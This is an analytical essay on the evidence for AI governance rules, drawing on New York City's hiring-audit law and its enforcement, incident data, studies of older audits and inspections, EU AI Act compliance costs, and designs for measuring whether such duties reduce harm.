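Some organisations that have policies don't seem ready to act on them. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, reports in *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) that 38% of respondents said their organisation had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier. But 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% didn't know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting one down or overriding it.

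A procedure may exist that the respondent has never heard of, but it would be of limited use in an emergency if security staff didn't know about it. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI auditing, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such gaps.

The McKinsey survey is consistent with this. It rates organisations from 1 to 4, where 2 means they are still integrating responsible-AI practices and 3 means all the necessary practices are in place. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year before.

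State auditors in New York examined four state agencies, including the prison service and the motor-vehicle department, and concluded that safeguards had not kept pace with the use of AI, Government Technology reported. In 2026 they criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, 2026). The city answered that its latest annual list included a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting more honestly or just using more AI.

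### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of a duty to audit AI and publish the results, because employers have had to comply since July 2023 and outsiders have checked what they did. An employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects or gives a high score to people of each sex and ethnic group. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish an audit that shows large disparities and keep using the tool.

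For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for these documents as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students looked at 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each.

| | Employers | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
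| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The low numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for a missing document:

- The employer doesn't use such a tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has done the audit but kept the results private to avoid legal trouble.
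- It notifies candidates by email or post.
- It published the documents somewhere hard to find.

An outsider can't tell these apart, largely because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law applies if an employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

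The sample consisted mostly of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about restaurants or warehouses. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search, in which they had already found 14 employers' audits, so the 5% figure is probably too high for similar employers.

The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 ratios between groups' selection rates below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may not have published them. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so the law did change its behaviour, but nobody knows whether the replacement was any fairer.

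A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), casts more doubt on the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.84. If another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, but all were women and the tool selected 15 of them, the true ratio would be 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools with acceptable published ratios could often fall below 0.8 if applicants with missing data were included.

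They also found that the required metrics don't match how employers use the tools. For a tool that scores candidates, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, the audit could miss a large gap between groups at that cutoff.

### What happened when the state checked the city

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the city's AI hiring law. The state comptroller audited its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the state auditors reviewed the same companies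 and found at least 17 potential problems.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that some of the issues concerned the auditor's independence or the data and methods. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published an audit, so the review couldn't catch companies that had failed to publish a required one.

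The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is weak reassurance, because it relied mainly on complaints and most test calls were misrouted. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them, citing limited resources. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the state's auditors concluded that it does.

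The EU AI Act avoids one of these weaknesses, because a provider that exempts a listed system must still enter it in a central database. But a provider that decides its system isn't on the list doesn't have to register it, so a missing entry will be as hard to interpret as a missing audit in New York.

Researchers can't tell from Local Law 144 whether audits reduce discrimination, because nobody collected comparable hiring figures before the law took effect, and the employers that publish no audit results may be the ones with the worst tools.

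### Can incident figures show an effect?

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This 55% rise doesn't mean governance is failing, because if AI use doubled over the same period, incidents per use would have fallen. The database also depends on what journalists and others notice, and Stanford HAI warns that it favours English-language media and prominent cases.

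Companies' own accounts are more positive but hard to believe as they stand. In the McKinsey survey, 25% of organisations said their responsible-AI policies had reduced the number of incidents, up from 17% a year earlier. Yet only 8% reported having any AI incident, the same share as in the previous survey. Some respondents may have been thinking of minor errors that they wouldn't call incidents. Others may have assumed that the policies worked.

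### Evidence from older rules

Research on factories and hospitals offers some indirect evidence. In a 2010 study of nearly 1,000 Californian companies, David Levine and Michael Toffel compared employers that adopted ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, with similar ones that didn't. The adopters grew faster and were more likely to survive. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. These differences may overstate the standard's effect, since well-run companies may be more likely to seek certification.

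ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to assess harm to people, whereas ISO 9001 wasn't written to prevent injuries. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore do more for safety than an ISO 9001 certificate, but it could mostly help companies win customers.

The evidence for inspections is better. In 2012, Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen to inspect. Random selection largely removes the bias that arises when better companies select themselves. Injury rates at 409 inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces, and injury costs fell by 26%.

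Who pays the auditor also matters. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that both companies and their auditors had reported false air-quality data. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, usually hired their own auditors. In an experiment with 473 plants there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) chose some at random, assigned their auditors, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants polluted less.

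Medical devices are the closest comparison for monitoring after release. Frederic Resnic and colleagues (2017) used a US registry of heart procedures to monitor a device that closes the artery afterwards. Patients who received it had vascular complications in 1.2% of cases, compared with 0.8% for similar patients with other devices. The first warnings came within a year of monitoring. The study shows that systematic monitoring can find a small difference that individual doctors would probably miss, but it does not show how many injuries the monitoring prevented.

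The findings on auditors and inspections should carry over fairly well to AI, because they depend on who pays the auditor and how likely cheating is to be caught. A notified body whose client chooses and pays it has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The medical example carries over less well, because hospitals record complications whichever device they use, while a bank can't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A medical device also stays the same for years, while the scoring tool may change every quarter.

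### What compliance costs

The Commission estimated the costs of the AI Act in its 2021 impact assessment and in a supporting study it commissioned. The estimates are for the original proposal.

| Cost | Estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for one high-risk system | €6,000–7,000 | An average system worth about €170,000 |
| Verifying that system | €3,000–7,500 | Same average system |
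| Human oversight by the deployer | €5,000–8,000 a year | Depends on the use |
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,400 a year | The company has no such system yet |

Together, the first two costs are 5% to 9% of the system's value. The quality management system can cost more than the AI system, but a company needs only one for all its products, and many companies already have part of it.

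Suppose the software company retrains its tool in order to comply, and this prevents 600 refusals of creditworthy people in group B each year. With every cost at the top of its range, the first year would cost €352,500 if only one bank used the tool, or about €590 per refusal prevented. With ten similar banks, the cost per refusal prevented would be about €70. If the company would have retrained the tool anyway, or if it only writes documents, the spending prevents no refusals.

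The actual costs are still uncertain because the high-risk duties haven't begun. Late standards raise these costs, since a provider without a standard to follow has to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what the Act requires.

### Objections to the general approach

Critics fear that procedure displaces safety, because filling in forms takes time that staff could use to improve the model. The experience in New York City supports them, since an audit there could satisfy the city's reviewers despite problems that other auditors noticed. Supporters reply that without a procedure many companies would never test on group B at all. Both arguments are plausible, and research on older rules suggests that regulators should prioritize procedures that lead to an independent measurement and cut those that only produce a description of the company's intentions.

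Another objection is that fundamental rights shouldn't be traded against benefits. The digital-rights organisation Access Now argued in 2021 that the EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks. Faster decisions for everyone else don't compensate a person refused a loan because of ethnic origin. The reply is that every lender makes mistakes, with or without AI, so someone has to estimate them and decide which to fix first. The AI Act also bans some uses outright and leaves discrimination law in force.

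The reply works when errors fall on everyone alike, but it is much weaker when one group bears most of them. The objection applies more to NIST's advice to weigh risks against benefits than to Article 9 of the Act, which is about reducing risk to the people affected. A company can use risk management to find unequal treatment, but it shouldn't excuse that treatment by pointing to the tool's overall benefits.

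Fixed costs also favour large firms. A quality management system costing €330,000 would take about 4% of annual turnover at a company with a turnover of €8 million, and 0.03% at one with €1 billion. In the IAPP survey, signs of a mature governance programme were more common in larger organisations. EU legislators have responded with simpler forms and lower fines for smaller companies. These measures help, but applicants need the same protection whatever the provider's size. Public funding for shared test data and testing facilities would therefore be better than exempting small companies from tests.

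Critics also say that rules change too slowly to keep up with AI models, as when ChatGPT appeared the year after the Commission's 2021 proposal. Defenders reply that a duty to test and monitor applies to whatever a company builds next, and that the EU can update a code of practice faster than a law. The criticism applies to lists of risks and computing thresholds, which need regular revision, but much less to the basic duty to look for harm.

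### Did the EU delay too much or change too little?

The Digital Omnibus has critics on both sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says Brussels has only given itself more time. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were more pleased, at least with the extra time.

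When the Commission published its plans in November 2025, European Digital Rights, a network of civil-society groups, called them a major rollback of digital protections. The European Union maintains that the simplifications don't reduce protection. That may be true of many of the requirements once they apply, but they don't begin until December 2027, so a person refused a loan early that year can't rely on them.

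The harm from the sixteen-month delay depends on whether the duties would have worked. If they would have led the software company to retrain its tool, the delay means that this one bank will refuse about 800 more creditworthy people in group B. If the company would have produced only paperwork, the delay doesn't harm applicants and saves the company money. Raposo's side and the civil-society groups therefore disagree partly about whether the duties would have worked, which nobody has measured.

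The lack of harmonised standards was a reasonable argument for postponing the full conformity assessment, but a weaker one for postponing everything, because companies can keep logs and report error rates for different groups without such standards. Legislators could have kept the original date for those two duties, which would have provided some protection and produced data from before the full rules begin.

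### How a study could measure the effect on harm

A good study would compare similar AI systems with and without a particular duty, and measure harm the same way in both. Incident reports and complaints wouldn't be adequate measures, because a company that looks harder for problems finds more of them.

The shortage of assessors could make it possible to measure whether outside tests reduce harm. Suppose EU authorities want outside tests of 200 credit-scoring tools but can manage only 100 a year. They could choose the first 100 by lot and test the rest in the second year. At the end of the first year, an independent body would estimate the wrongful refusal rate in group B for all 200 tools, ideally from small random lending experiments. Because the tools were chosen at random, a clear difference between the two halves would probably be due to the tests.

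The number of tools matters more than the number of applicants. If measured refusal rates have a standard deviation of *s* across tools, and each half contains *n* tools, the smallest effect the study has an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*). With a standard deviation of 4 percentage points and 100 tools in each half, that is 1.6 points, small enough to detect a fall from 15% to 13%. With 20 tools in each half, it is 3.5 points, so a small country couldn't do the study alone.

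Without random assignment, researchers could compare tools sold just before December 2027, which are exempt from the high-risk duties, with those sold just after. But providers choose their release dates, and those with weak tools have a reason to release them before the deadline. Researchers could also compare places with different laws, though Colorado repealed its 2024 law before anyone had to comply, which removed one such comparison.

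Any of these designs works better with figures from before the duties begin. The Commission could pay a few dozen banks to run small lending experiments in 2027 and repeat them two years later. It would have to publish the results whatever they were, and agree on the measure in advance so that neither the banks nor the regulators could choose a flattering one afterwards.
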